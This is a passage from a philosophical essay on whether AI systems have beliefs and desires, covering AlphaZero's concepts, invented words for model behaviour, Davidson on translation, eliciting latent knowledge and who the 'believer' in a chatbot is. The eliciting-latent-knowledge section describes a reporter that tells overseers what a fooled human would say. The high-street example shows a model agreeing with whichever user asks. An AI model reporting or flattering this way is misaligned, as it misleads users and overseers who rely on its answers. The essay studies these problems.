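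The 2026 experiments are more useful for telling a blunder from a plan. If the travel model booked Brussels once in 30 identical attempts, the booking was probably a slip and not a sign of a hidden motive. If it booked Brussels every time, the choice had a systematic cause, such as the strike, a wrong belief about the timetable, or a goal that nobody intended.

### A reasoner that saw every consequence

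In the standard logic of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962, you believe whatever is true in every situation that your beliefs leave open, so you believe all the logical consequences of your beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*, because it is plainly untrue of people. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but someone who learns the rules doesn't thereby know the answer. The astronaut who got his sum wrong also missed a consequence of what he believed, though in a much smaller problem.

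A reasoner without this limitation would be the ideal that Dennett's method starts from. It would find chess as simple as we find noughts and crosses. If it knew Deep Blue's program, it would also have no Vingean uncertainty, since it would immediately see every move the program would make, much as Nozick's Martians do.

Such a reasoner still couldn't work out by logic alone which card is on top of the pack or whether Jay will go to the party. It would need evidence, and it could be unsure or wrong. On most theories, it could have beliefs about such things. Its beliefs about mathematics would be stranger. We can partly explain what a student writes in an exam by saying that she believes one theorem and doubts another. If a reasoner saw every theorem as soon as it had the axioms, we could never explain its actions this way.

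A still more capable being would also know every fact about the world. William Alston considered such a being in "Does God Have Beliefs?" (1986) and concluded that it would have no beliefs. He suggested that God's knowledge is best understood as immediate awareness of the facts themselves. Humans need beliefs because we aren't directly aware of most facts and have to rely on something that stands in for them and may be false. A being that was directly aware of every fact wouldn't need a stand-in.

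Many philosophers would reject Alston's claim that God knows things without believing them, because they think that knowing something includes believing it. A dispositionalist could add that God would presumably give the right answer when asked and act accordingly, which is what believers do. Alston's reply depends on treating belief as a particular kind of state and not merely a pattern in what someone says and does. Interpretationists and representationalists therefore disagree even about a perfect mind. Desire is less affected, since a mind can know exactly how things are and still want them to be different.

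No machine could reach this limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program does stop, that follows from its instructions, but no general method can identify every program that won't. More speed and memory can't overcome this. Even finite problems can quickly have too many possibilities to check. A chess game with 35 choices at each of 80 turns has 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, possible sequences of moves. A machine can use methods that ignore most of them, but it then has to rely on estimates that may be wrong.

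A machine also isn't directly aware of facts in Alston's sense. It gets information through sensors, text or other inputs, stores it, and acts on what it has stored. However capable it is, it can be misled, as Schwitzgebel's nursing robot was when it went to the drawer for pills that someone had moved.

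## Concepts that humans do not have

We could easily say what the nursing robot believed when it went to the drawer, because pills and drawers are familiar things. But if AlphaZero gives up a pawn because of some feature of the position that no chess player has ever noticed, we might be sure that it believes something about the position and still be unable to say what.

In that case we have the right word for the attitude but lack words for its content (a *content gap*). The attitude word could also be wrong (an *attitude gap*). To choose a move, AlphaZero relies on an estimate of how well the game will go from each position. The estimate can be accurate or inaccurate, like a belief, but it also leads the program to favour some positions over others, like a desire. It may be neither. An attitude gap would mean that folk psychology is the wrong theory of the machine, and not just incomplete,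 as it is with a content gap.

### What a dog believes about a bone

We already face a content gap with animals. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, imagined a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs at that spot. It is hard to explain this without saying Fido wants the bone and believes it is buried there. But he doesn't know what bones do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were that hopelessly ignorant about bones, we wouldn't say she had any beliefs about them.

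The philosopher David Armstrong thought we can't say exactly what a dog believes because we don't know enough about dogs. On his view, we use "bone" to refer roughly to whatever Fido has in mind, and animal psychologists may eventually discover exactly what that is. Stich replied that this discovery wouldn't help. Even if psychologists listed every combination of shape, texture and molecules that makes Fido react as he does to bones, we couldn't say he believes that an object with that geometry and chemistry is in front of him, because only someone who knew some geometry and chemistry could believe that.

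Stich concluded that we can state the content of someone's belief only if she shares many of our related beliefs. Since most people do, we rarely notice that we expect a belief both to play a certain role in the mind and to have a content we can state. In more exotic subjects, including artefacts, a state may play that role without having a content we can state. If we call it a belief, we can't say whether it is true. If we don't, we must also deny that a scientist of the distant future believes her own theory if it is different enough from anything we know. Stich's answer to whether animals have beliefs, adapted from his young son, was "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thought that our concept of belief doesn't settle such cases.

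Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject this argument partly because it makes human belief more intellectual than it is and so sets too high a standard for animals. They prefer criteria that researchers can test. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), the first of their four criteria is flexible use of information about the world, and some birds have beliefs by these criteria. Such a test could show that a machine has a belief before anyone can say what the belief is.

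A superhuman machine would have concepts that we lack, just as we have concepts that dogs lack. A review of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books suggests that the concepts of a more advanced physics may be as far beyond us as calculus is beyond a dog. When a dog responds to a bone, we can at least describe what triggers the response, because we know far more about bones than the dog does. If a machine responded to something for which we had no concept, we might have to acquire the concept before we could describe even the trigger.

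### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human chess players lacked, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these probably involved something it had learned late. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of an inferior one. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

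v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The concept had to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information. In tests, the method recovered familiar chess concepts well, and strengthening a concept inside the network could improve the network's play on puzzles that called for that concept.

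The researchers applied two filters because many of the vectors they found represented something players already knew or fitted only one position.

- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
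- **Novelty:** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

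| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Puzzles per stage | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

One grandmaster missed AlphaZero's idea in all four early puzzles on a concept, then found it in two of four new ones. In one of the early puzzles, the natural move is to develop a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first puts it on a different square, where it provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and only then retreats it to the good one. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king more exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this plan combined them in an unusual way.

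Another concept involved valuing space over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards, so Schut and colleagues concluded that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

The results are encouraging, but 52 puzzles are not many. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A player who matches more of AlphaZero's moves may not have learned its concept, since a different rule of thumb might lead to the same moves.

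It is also unclear how new the concepts were. The novelty filter compared the network's own responses to two sets of games, so a concept could pass even if some grandmasters already understood it but rarely had reason to use it. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from human players largely in how it weighs and combines concepts. It gives less weight than people do to material and more to space and active pieces. If they are right, a patient commentator could use ordinary chess language to describe much of what it has learned.

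The study doesn't show whether any of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding. The pupil in the teaching test was another network, so people might be unable to learn a concept that passed, or able to learn one that failed. Some of the 97.6% of vectors that failed may also have represented nothing useful, so that figure doesn't measure what people can't learn. The grandmaster who didn't learn a concept might have done so with more examples or more time. The method also misses any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction. World-class players could apparently learn some of what AlphaZero knows in a limited time, but nobody knows how much of it they could never learn.

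### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and had no names for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that we will need such names. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even when their concepts look alike. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages us to assume that the network has our concept of sentiment. Calling its concept "sentiment_M" would remind us to find out how it differs from ours. Chalmers mentions a similar case, in which a feature that researchers had identified with the Golden Gate Bridge could also respond to other bridges.

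A good new word would also be more useful than either a complete record of the network's calculations or a vague summary of its behaviour, and we could combine it with words we already have. One objection is that existing words are enough if we use many of them. Hewitt and his co-authors reply that a long description may always be possible, but that describing a house every time we wanted to mention one would be very awkward. So they defend new words as convenient, but concede that we could close the content gap without them. They also acknowledge that we can name a concept without understanding it.

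Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) later taught a model new words and asked it to explain them. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. After training on examples, Gemma gave one-sentence answers when asked for the kind of answer the word named.

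Researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of an invented word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never encountered the invented word, but the same request reduced the median length of its replies from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*. In another case, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering. Not every suggested word worked, since asking for a "record" answer didn't shorten the replies.

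These examples are almost the reverse of the AlphaZero study, because brevity and flattery are human concepts that the researchers chose, and only Gemma's words for them were strange. Gemma could often explain the invented words in plain English. The researchers had another model turn Gemma's answers to a questionnaire into a longer description of each word. On average, these descriptions produced 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the invented words.

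Researchers also tried a less familiar concept, an answer that a stronger model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. An invented word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when Gemma was shown five examples. People have no everyday word for this concept, although they can define it in a sentence.

A strange word may also just be a mistake. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught a different model a word for answers suited to young children. When they asked it to describe such answers, it sometimes coined words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts at the word they had taught it, which had appeared in questions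 but which the model had never been trained to write.

### Davidson on untranslatable concepts

In all of these cases, people could translate at least part of what the machine had learned. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't even make sense of a set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable into ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who can translate each other's languages share a set of concepts. Someone with wholly different concepts would therefore have a language that we couldn't translate at all.
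2. To recognise it as a language, we would need a test that doesn't depend on translating it. The usual suggestions are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
3. We can organise only something that has parts. Nobody can organise a closet without arranging the things in it. A language that organised the world would have to pick out things in it much as ours does, so we could translate some of it.
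4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. So the alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
5. We don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. To say when a foreign sentence is true, we have to give its meaning in our own words, as when we say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
6. We therefore can't make sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

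The fifth step is the most doubtful. We can suppose that an inscription in an undeciphered script is true without having any idea what it means. Davidson could reply that we are imagining that somebody could translate it, but it isn't obvious that the translator has to be human.

Nagel thought that views like Davidson's wrongly limit reality to what human minds can grasp. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* describes the position he attacked as the claim that a being with roughly our mental capacities could conceive of anything that exists. Nagel compared us with people whose mental age never passes nine. They would be wrong to conclude that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive, and we could be making the same mistake. Davidson was writing about concepts rather than everything that exists, but these people would also be wrong to deny that anyone has concepts they can't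 grasp.

They would still share many concepts with the rest of us, so translation between us would fail only in part. Davidson accepted that this can happen, because we can see where translation fails if most of it succeeds. But he thought that nothing could then force us to say that the other person has different concepts and not just different opinions. In his example, your friend points at a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, a similar type. If he can see it clearly, he has more plausibly used the word differently than misjudged where the masts are. But we could interpret him in other ways if we also changed what we say about his beliefs.

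AlphaZero is a good example of partial failure. It has no language, but we share the board, the rules and a definition of winning with it, so the grandmasters could tell that it valued something they had overlooked. It may have a new concept of advantage, or it may have the ordinary concept and unusual opinions about which positions are advantageous. On Davidson's view, there may be no fact that decides between these descriptions. His argument therefore doesn't rule out machine concepts that we lack, but it suggests that we could recognise them only where we already understood much of what the machine was doing.

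Davidson considered whether small differences could add up to a complete failure of translation. He imagined that we could translate the language of Saturn, and Saturnians could translate the language of Pluto, but we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating it. The same question arises if we ask one model to explain another's concepts, as the researchers did when they had a second model summarise Gemma's answers. Their partial solution was to check whether the explanation changed Gemma's behaviour in the right way.

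Other differences might go deeper than vocabulary. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that the facts that determine what an AI system's words mean will differ somewhat from those that determine what ours mean. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes several possibilities they raise. A machine might use a predicate like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. Such a word is odd, but we can define it. More radically, a machine's sentences might contain nothing like names and predicates, or it might have no sentences that are true or false, only something like instructions for adjusting probabilities. Eklund thinks languages with a radically different structure are possible, though he sees complications.

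To believe something is to regard it as true, so the word "believes" would be hard to apply to a state that can't be true or false. If the contents of a machine's states were strange enough, we would lack concepts for its attitudes as well as for those contents.

### Whether machines and people converge

The content gap may be small if any capable system has to represent the world in much the same way. AlphaZero provides some evidence for this. It learned chess without studying human games, yet Schut and colleagues cite earlier work that found human-like concepts in its network. Language models are weaker evidence, because they may have copied our concepts from the human writing they learn from.

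In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence came from comparing vision models with language models on pictures and their captions. The more capable the models were, the more closely they matched in which items they represented as similar. But the match reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two systems could also represent the same items as similar and still divide them into different concepts.

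Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between people and machines to widen. They point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about why. They also argue that a superhuman machine will by definition do things that we don't know how to do. But a machine can surpass people without having concepts that they lack. Schut and colleagues note that its advantage may come from calculating more, reasoning in new ways from existing knowledge, or knowing things that people don't. For example, a chess program that used only human concepts but looked thirty moves ahead would still beat every grandmaster.

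The evidence from chess is also biased towards concepts that humans already have, because a probe trained to look for a named concept, such as king safety, can't discover one that has no name. In the layer where researchers looked for new concepts, positions from AlphaZero's games produced activations that varied along about 5% more dimensions than positions from human games did. This suggests that the network represented something extra in its own games, but it doesn't show whether people would find it hard to understand. Overall, the evidence favours substantial overlap between human and machine concepts, at least where both have to deal with the same things, but gives much less reason to expect complete overlap.

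Machines may also resemble one another more than they resemble us. The word "lack" meant brevity to both Gemma and Gemini, but not to people. Google made both models, so the shared meaning may reflect similar training rather than a general tendency.

### Getting an answer from a better predictor

Sometimes we only need a true answer to a question in our own terms, and can get by without learning the machine's concepts. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of getting such an answer in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault, and a powerful network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. Anyone watching the screen will think the diamond is safe. The network may need to represent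 what really happened in order to predict the picture accurately, and we would like to get that information out of it.

We could train a second network, called a *reporter*, to read the predictor's activations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" We would train it on cases in which people know the answer. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

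- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into our words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the screen would say, and says that.

They give different answers only when the screen would fool a person, and in those cases we can't supply the right answers for training. More examples that we can answer won't help, just as more games couldn't show whether AlphaZero wanted to win. Checking the answers for consistency may not help much either, because a person who has been fooled can still have perfectly consistent opinions.

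A direct translator may also be harder to build than a human simulator if the predictor has no concept of a diamond. The predictor might track physical details that we never consider, and a translator would have to compute which combinations of them mean the diamond is still there. For example, if the thief might have replaced the diamond with an excellent copy, the translator would have to account for the fact that we care about the difference, even though it may be irrelevant to predicting what the camera shows. A human simulator doesn't need to do any of this, because it only has to model people.

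The philosopher David Lewis imagined interpreting a man called Karl from the physical facts alone. Chalmers recalls that Lewis wanted to know Karl's beliefs both as Karl would express them and as we would. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a continuous record of the most relevant propositional attitudes in an AI system. If such a log used only the machine's own concepts, it could be completely accurate and a guard reading it still might not know whether to call the police.

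People can still get answers to some questions from a machine whose concepts they lack. A beginner can use AlphaZero to find out reliably whether White is winning, although she couldn't follow the reasons for its evaluation. She knows what winning is, and she can check the program's record over many games. A predictor's answers about the contents of a vault would be much harder to check if nobody could ever find out what was in it.

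### Whether "belief" is the right word at all

Apart from a few sceptics, everyone discussed so far has assumed that if a machine represents something, "believes" and "wants" are suitable words for its attitudes. Eliminativists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland expect a mature science to do without these words even for people. Paul Churchland argued in a 1981 paper that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, has made little progress since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with what neuroscience is discovering about the brain.

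Some critics reply that eliminativism refutes itself, since its defenders apparently believe that nobody believes anything. Churchland compared this reply to a defence of vitalism, the old theory that living things contain a vital spirit. A vitalist could object that anyone who denies the spirit must be dead, and so can't mean what he says, but this objection assumes that vitalism is true. The charge of self-refutation likewise assumes that only someone with beliefs can make an assertion, and an eliminativist would expect a better theory to correct that assumption.

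In 1989 William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon applied eliminativism to neural networks. In folk psychology, beliefs are separate states, so a woman may have two beliefs that would each give her a reason to go out, yet go out because of only one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The network stored all sixteen in the same set of weights, so no part of it seemed to be the belief that dogs have fur, and it made little sense to ask which stored belief had produced an answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the folk-psychological sense.

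Their argument doesn't affect interpretationists, who never required a separate internal state for each belief. It is also less persuasive for larger networks. Othello-GPT's information about each square was spread over many units, yet researchers could still alter the information about one square separately. But nobody has shown that everything we might say a language model believes is stored this way.

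Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and allows that AI systems may need a framework of their own. He expects us to keep using some representational notions, because it is hard to explain people or AI systems without something close to goals and models of the world. His generalized attitudes are meant to provide such notions. They loosen the ideas of both belief and content, since what a system represents doesn't need the structure of a sentence. For example, a mouse may have something like a map of the places it knows, which can be accurate or inaccurate without being made of words.

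He also thinks that one principle of folk psychology will carry over to machines, namely that a system with a goal will tend to do what its model of the world indicates will achieve that goal. This is plausibly part of having goals and models, so a state that didn't work this way wouldn't be a goal. Other principles may not carry over. For instance, people who want something badly often deceive themselves about their chances of getting it, but we have no particular reason to expect this of every machine.

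Chalmers acknowledges that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a machine's actions better. But he thinks it may leave out the reasons for those actions and miss patterns that many different machines share, much as Dennett's Martians missed what all orders for General Motors shares had in common.

An eliminativist could answer that "goal" and "model" will survive only because they imply so little. Chalmers is willing to apply them to a thermostat, and we learn little about either a thermostat or a superintelligence from a word that fits both. His reply supports a very general kind of explanation, but not the rich everyday concept of belief that the Churchlands attacked. He thinks there are several concepts similar to belief, and that disputes about which one is *really* belief are at least partly about words.

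AlphaZero's estimate of a position shows why these more general terms may need refining too. We could call the estimate part of the program's model and locate the program's goal in the rule that makes its search favour high estimates. This division is reasonable, but it gives the program nothing much like Nora's desire for tea, which she could have without currently acting on it. Chalmers expects researchers to revise their categories of attitude as they learn more. They could define a new attitude for states like this estimate, much as Hewitt and colleagues invent words for contents, and then see whether it explains the program's moves better than "belief" and "desire" do.

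## Which thing has the beliefs and desires

Anyone who says that a machine believes or wants something should be able to say which thing has the belief or desire. This is rarely difficult with people. If Nora wants tea, the person who wants it is the same person who walks to the kettle, drinks the tea and remembers it later. She has one body and one continuing history, and people take both for granted in everyday talk about beliefs and desires.

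If a language model has beliefs and desires, it isn't obvious which thing has them. The same weights can run on many computers at once, in thousands of conversations, and nothing from one conversation reaches another unless developers have added a shared memory. Engineers can copy the weights exactly, and users can have the model speak as a tutor, a pirate or a villain.

Suppose a town is thinking of closing its high street to cars. Ana supports the plan and asks a language model how it would affect the shops. The model answers that trade would rise and helps her write to the council. The same afternoon Ben, who owns a shop there, asks the same model. It answers that trade would fall and drafts his objection. Neither of them asked it to take a side.

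If a human consultant had done this, we would think that she had lied to Ana or Ben, changed her mind, or forgotten what she told Ana. Each of these explanations depends on her being one person with one history. We could say that the model has contradictory beliefs, that it has no belief about the shops, or that Ana and Ben talked to two different believers.

### The model and its hardware

The model is the obvious candidate, since the same weights produced both answers. If it is the believer, it seems to have contradictory beliefs. People do too, but they can try to resolve a contradiction when they notice it. The model has no opportunity to notice this one, because no single run of it receives both conversations. It may be more accurate to say that the model has no belief about the shops, since a belief should stay fairly stable from one setting to another. Its tendency to agree with the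 user does seem stable.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to neither the abstract model nor the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains Chalmers's reasons. A model's weights are only numbers, and they produce no answers until a computer uses them in a calculation. The computers that do the calculating handle many users' conversations together, and a company can move a conversation between them without the user noticing. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote an example from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, in which one step of a conversation runs in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. If a computer in Virginia processed part of Ana's conversation and part of Ben's, it would be odd to say that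 the computer had an opinion about their high street.

### A conversation as the believer

The candidate that Chalmers prefers is the *thread*. Each time Ana sends a message, some computer receives the record of the conversation so far and continues it. The thread is the whole series of these steps, each of which inherits its record from the one before. Ana's thread and Ben's thread are different things, so on this view they disagree with each other and neither contradicts itself. (Chalmers ascribes only quasi-beliefs to them, since he doesn't assume that either has a mind.)

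We treat things similar to threads as real, even if a thread may not seem solid enough to have opinions. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart, yet a customer can put a book in it and find the book there later. Chalmers also compares threads with the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. Each employee is one person if identity depends on the body, but may be two if it depends on memories and other psychological links. Chalmers leans towards the second view.

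Birch denies that passing on a written record is enough to preserve the same believer. British patients used to see the same doctor every time, he says, but now they see a different one who reads their notes. Even detailed transcripts would not make the new doctor the same person as the old one. Keeling and Street reply that two doctors differ in countless ways, whereas two running copies of a model are exact duplicates. If the new doctor had all the old one's memories and habits of thought, they argue, Birch's conclusion would be much less obvious. They admit that this reply doesn't cover every case, because a company may send a simple question to a small model and the next question to a larger one.

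Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also think the transcript isn't enough. They argue that as a model reads a text, it carries forward internal representations that resemble mental states, and that these connect one moment to the next more richly than the words alone. Their preferred candidate is the *virtual instance*, one model's continuous processing of a conversation, regardless of which computers run it. If the company switched models halfway through Ana's conversation, her thread would continue but the virtual instance would end.

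Congdon takes the worry about switching further. He expects that engineers could alternate between two models at every word and still get coherent text, and he concludes that threads exist only at the level of single tokens, if they exist at all. But if beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour, the believer has to last at least as long as the behaviour, and a believer that lasted for one word could hardly explain why the model wrote Ana a whole letter in favour of the plan.

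### Characters with minds of their own

Users usually feel that they are talking to somebody, such as a friendly assistant with a name. Keeling and Street call this apparent person a *character*. Birch thinks that users project a lasting character onto the conversation, much as people watching an animation of moving triangles see the triangles as having goals. Keeling and Street argue that characters can really have beliefs and desires, at least if Dennett was right that to have them is to be efficiently and reliably predictable in those terms.

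They begin with a game of Dungeons & Dragons, whose characters don't have minds. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum plays a bard who follows the queen everywhere. Callum can predict what the queen will say from her desire to keep order at court. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen, and only Roberta's mind explains what happens when she steps out of her role. So attributing minds only to the two players explains the game better than attributing minds to their characters as well.

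A chatbot's character would likewise have no mind of its own if someone else's mind, such as the user's, explained its behaviour. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball and names it Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson was thinking, because the ball never does anything that could show either of them to be wrong. But two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

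The other possibility is that the model plays characters as Roberta plays the queen. Keeling and Street reject this because several models may contribute to one character, and because a model's behaviour outside assistant conversations often makes no psychological sense. They conclude that the mind belongs to the character, which exists in the exchange between the user and one or more models. A character can therefore survive a change of model. In *The Princess Bride*, several men in turn become the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues as long as each successor has the same dispositions and maintains the links to what came before.

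On this view, Ana and Ben each talked to a character with its own belief about the shops. But the argument that ruled out the queen's mind could also undermine this conclusion. A single tendency to agree with the user explains both answers and predicts what the model will tell the next person who asks. Ana could test whether her character believed its answer by telling it that she now opposes the plan. If it immediately replied that trade would fall, it probably had no belief about the shops even within her conversation. If it stood by its forecast and gave the same reasons, the case for two believers would be stronger.

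Ana and Ben may both say they talked to the same assistant, because it sounded the same. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) compares this with recognising an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour, which a listener can do even when someone else is playing. Similarly, users may recognise the style of Anthropic's model Claude without identifying any individual that wrote both replies.

Beckmann and Butlin consider the *model-persona view*, on which all the stretches of text that activate the same persona in the same model belong to one mind. If Ana's and Ben's conversations both activated the default assistant, one mind told them opposite things, and it may have contradictory beliefs after all. Researchers have found patterns of activation that go with particular personas, but the view requires personas to occupy distinct and stable regions of the network's activations, and the evidence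 for that is still preliminary.

### Role-play and the sentence "it wants X"

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives a more cautious account. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) separates the bare model, which only continues text, from the whole system that talks to people. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. He thinks a simple question-answering system doesn't, because it doesn't inhabit the world people share and so can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do.

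In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) therefore suggest describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use familiar mental words for the role without ascribing human characteristics to the model. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes the model as a simulator that generates many possible characters at once. The model that helped Ana could have continued her conversation as a supporter of the plan or as an opponent, and neither position would have been its real opinion. Shanahan doesn't expect this to be true of every future system. He thinks that access to the outside world makes literal talk of belief more appropriate, and that a longer life and a lasting memory might do the same for talk of desires and selfhood.

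Suppose Ana says of her assistant, "It wants the council to close the road." *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) sets out three ways to interpret such a statement.

If chatbots are *mindless machines*, her sentence is false and she shouldn't say it. Shevlin rejects the common argument that next-word prediction explains everything a chatbot does, for the same reason as Grzankowski and colleagues. But he accepts that some mental words apply only when a state comes about in the right way. For example, people who can't form mental images can still work out how an object would look if it were rotated, and we say that they do it without a mental image rather than with a different kind of mental image. "Nausea" probably also requires a particular kind of body. Shevlin thinks that "believes" and "wants" have much looser requirements.

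If chatbots are *mere roleplayers*, Ana's sentence is literally false but useful, like saying that the bard wants to please the queen. This view fits one case well, in which a Claude model running a small vending business at Anthropic announced it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intentions explain the performance. If nothing behind the chatbot has intentions, it is hard to explain how it stays in character while it searches the web, takes in new information and cooperates with other agents. Keeling and Street can explain this, because they think the model gives rise to the character's mind as a brain gives rise to a person's, but on their view the character is no longer merely a role.

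If chatbots are *minimal cognitive agents*, Ana's sentence may be literally true to a limited degree. Shevlin suggests that a state can be more or less like a typical human belief in several respects, including how it responds to evidence, how widely the believer uses it in reasoning, and how much feeling comes with it. We could treat desire the same way. We would have much more reason to say that an agent wants the road closed if it followed the council's agenda for months and tried a new approach after each setback than to say so of an assistant that wrote one letter for Ana.

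Anyone who accepts this third framework still has to say what "it" refers to. Ana's sentence could be true of her thread but false of the model, because the model was also helping Ben keep the road open.

### When a team believes something

A superhuman system might be a team of many agents, each doing a small part of the work. The team as a whole would then be another candidate for having beliefs and desires. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some human groups, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. On their account, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, the ability to act on both, and an organisation that keeps these states reasonably consistent.

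Voting doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose three AI agents have to decide whether a software update is ready. They agree that it is ready if and only if the code works, the backups are complete, and the users have been warned.

| | Code works | Backups complete | Users warned | Update ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent C | yes | yes | no | no |
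| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Even though each agent's opinions are consistent, a team that settles every question by majority vote contradicts itself here, because it accepts that each condition holds and unanimously denies that the update is ready. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. For connected questions like these, a rule that counts all members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question, can't guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of consistent opinions.

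The team can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the three conditions and deducing the rest. It then concludes that the update is ready, which every member denies. If the team records this conclusion, relies on it in later decisions and releases the update, we can explain its behaviour by saying that the team believed the update was ready, even though no member did.

A critic could use the Dungeons & Dragons argument here, since the members' votes and the voting rule already explain what this small team did. But if a team had ten thousand agents exchanging more messages than anyone could follow, ascribing beliefs and goals to it might be the only practical way to predict what it would do. An interpretationist would count that in favour of the team having a mind. A representationalist would look for something in the team that functions as a belief, such as an entry in a shared file that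 the agents consult before acting. The team could have a goal in the same way, even if no agent shared it. An agent that only checks backups doesn't need to want the update released, or even to know about it.

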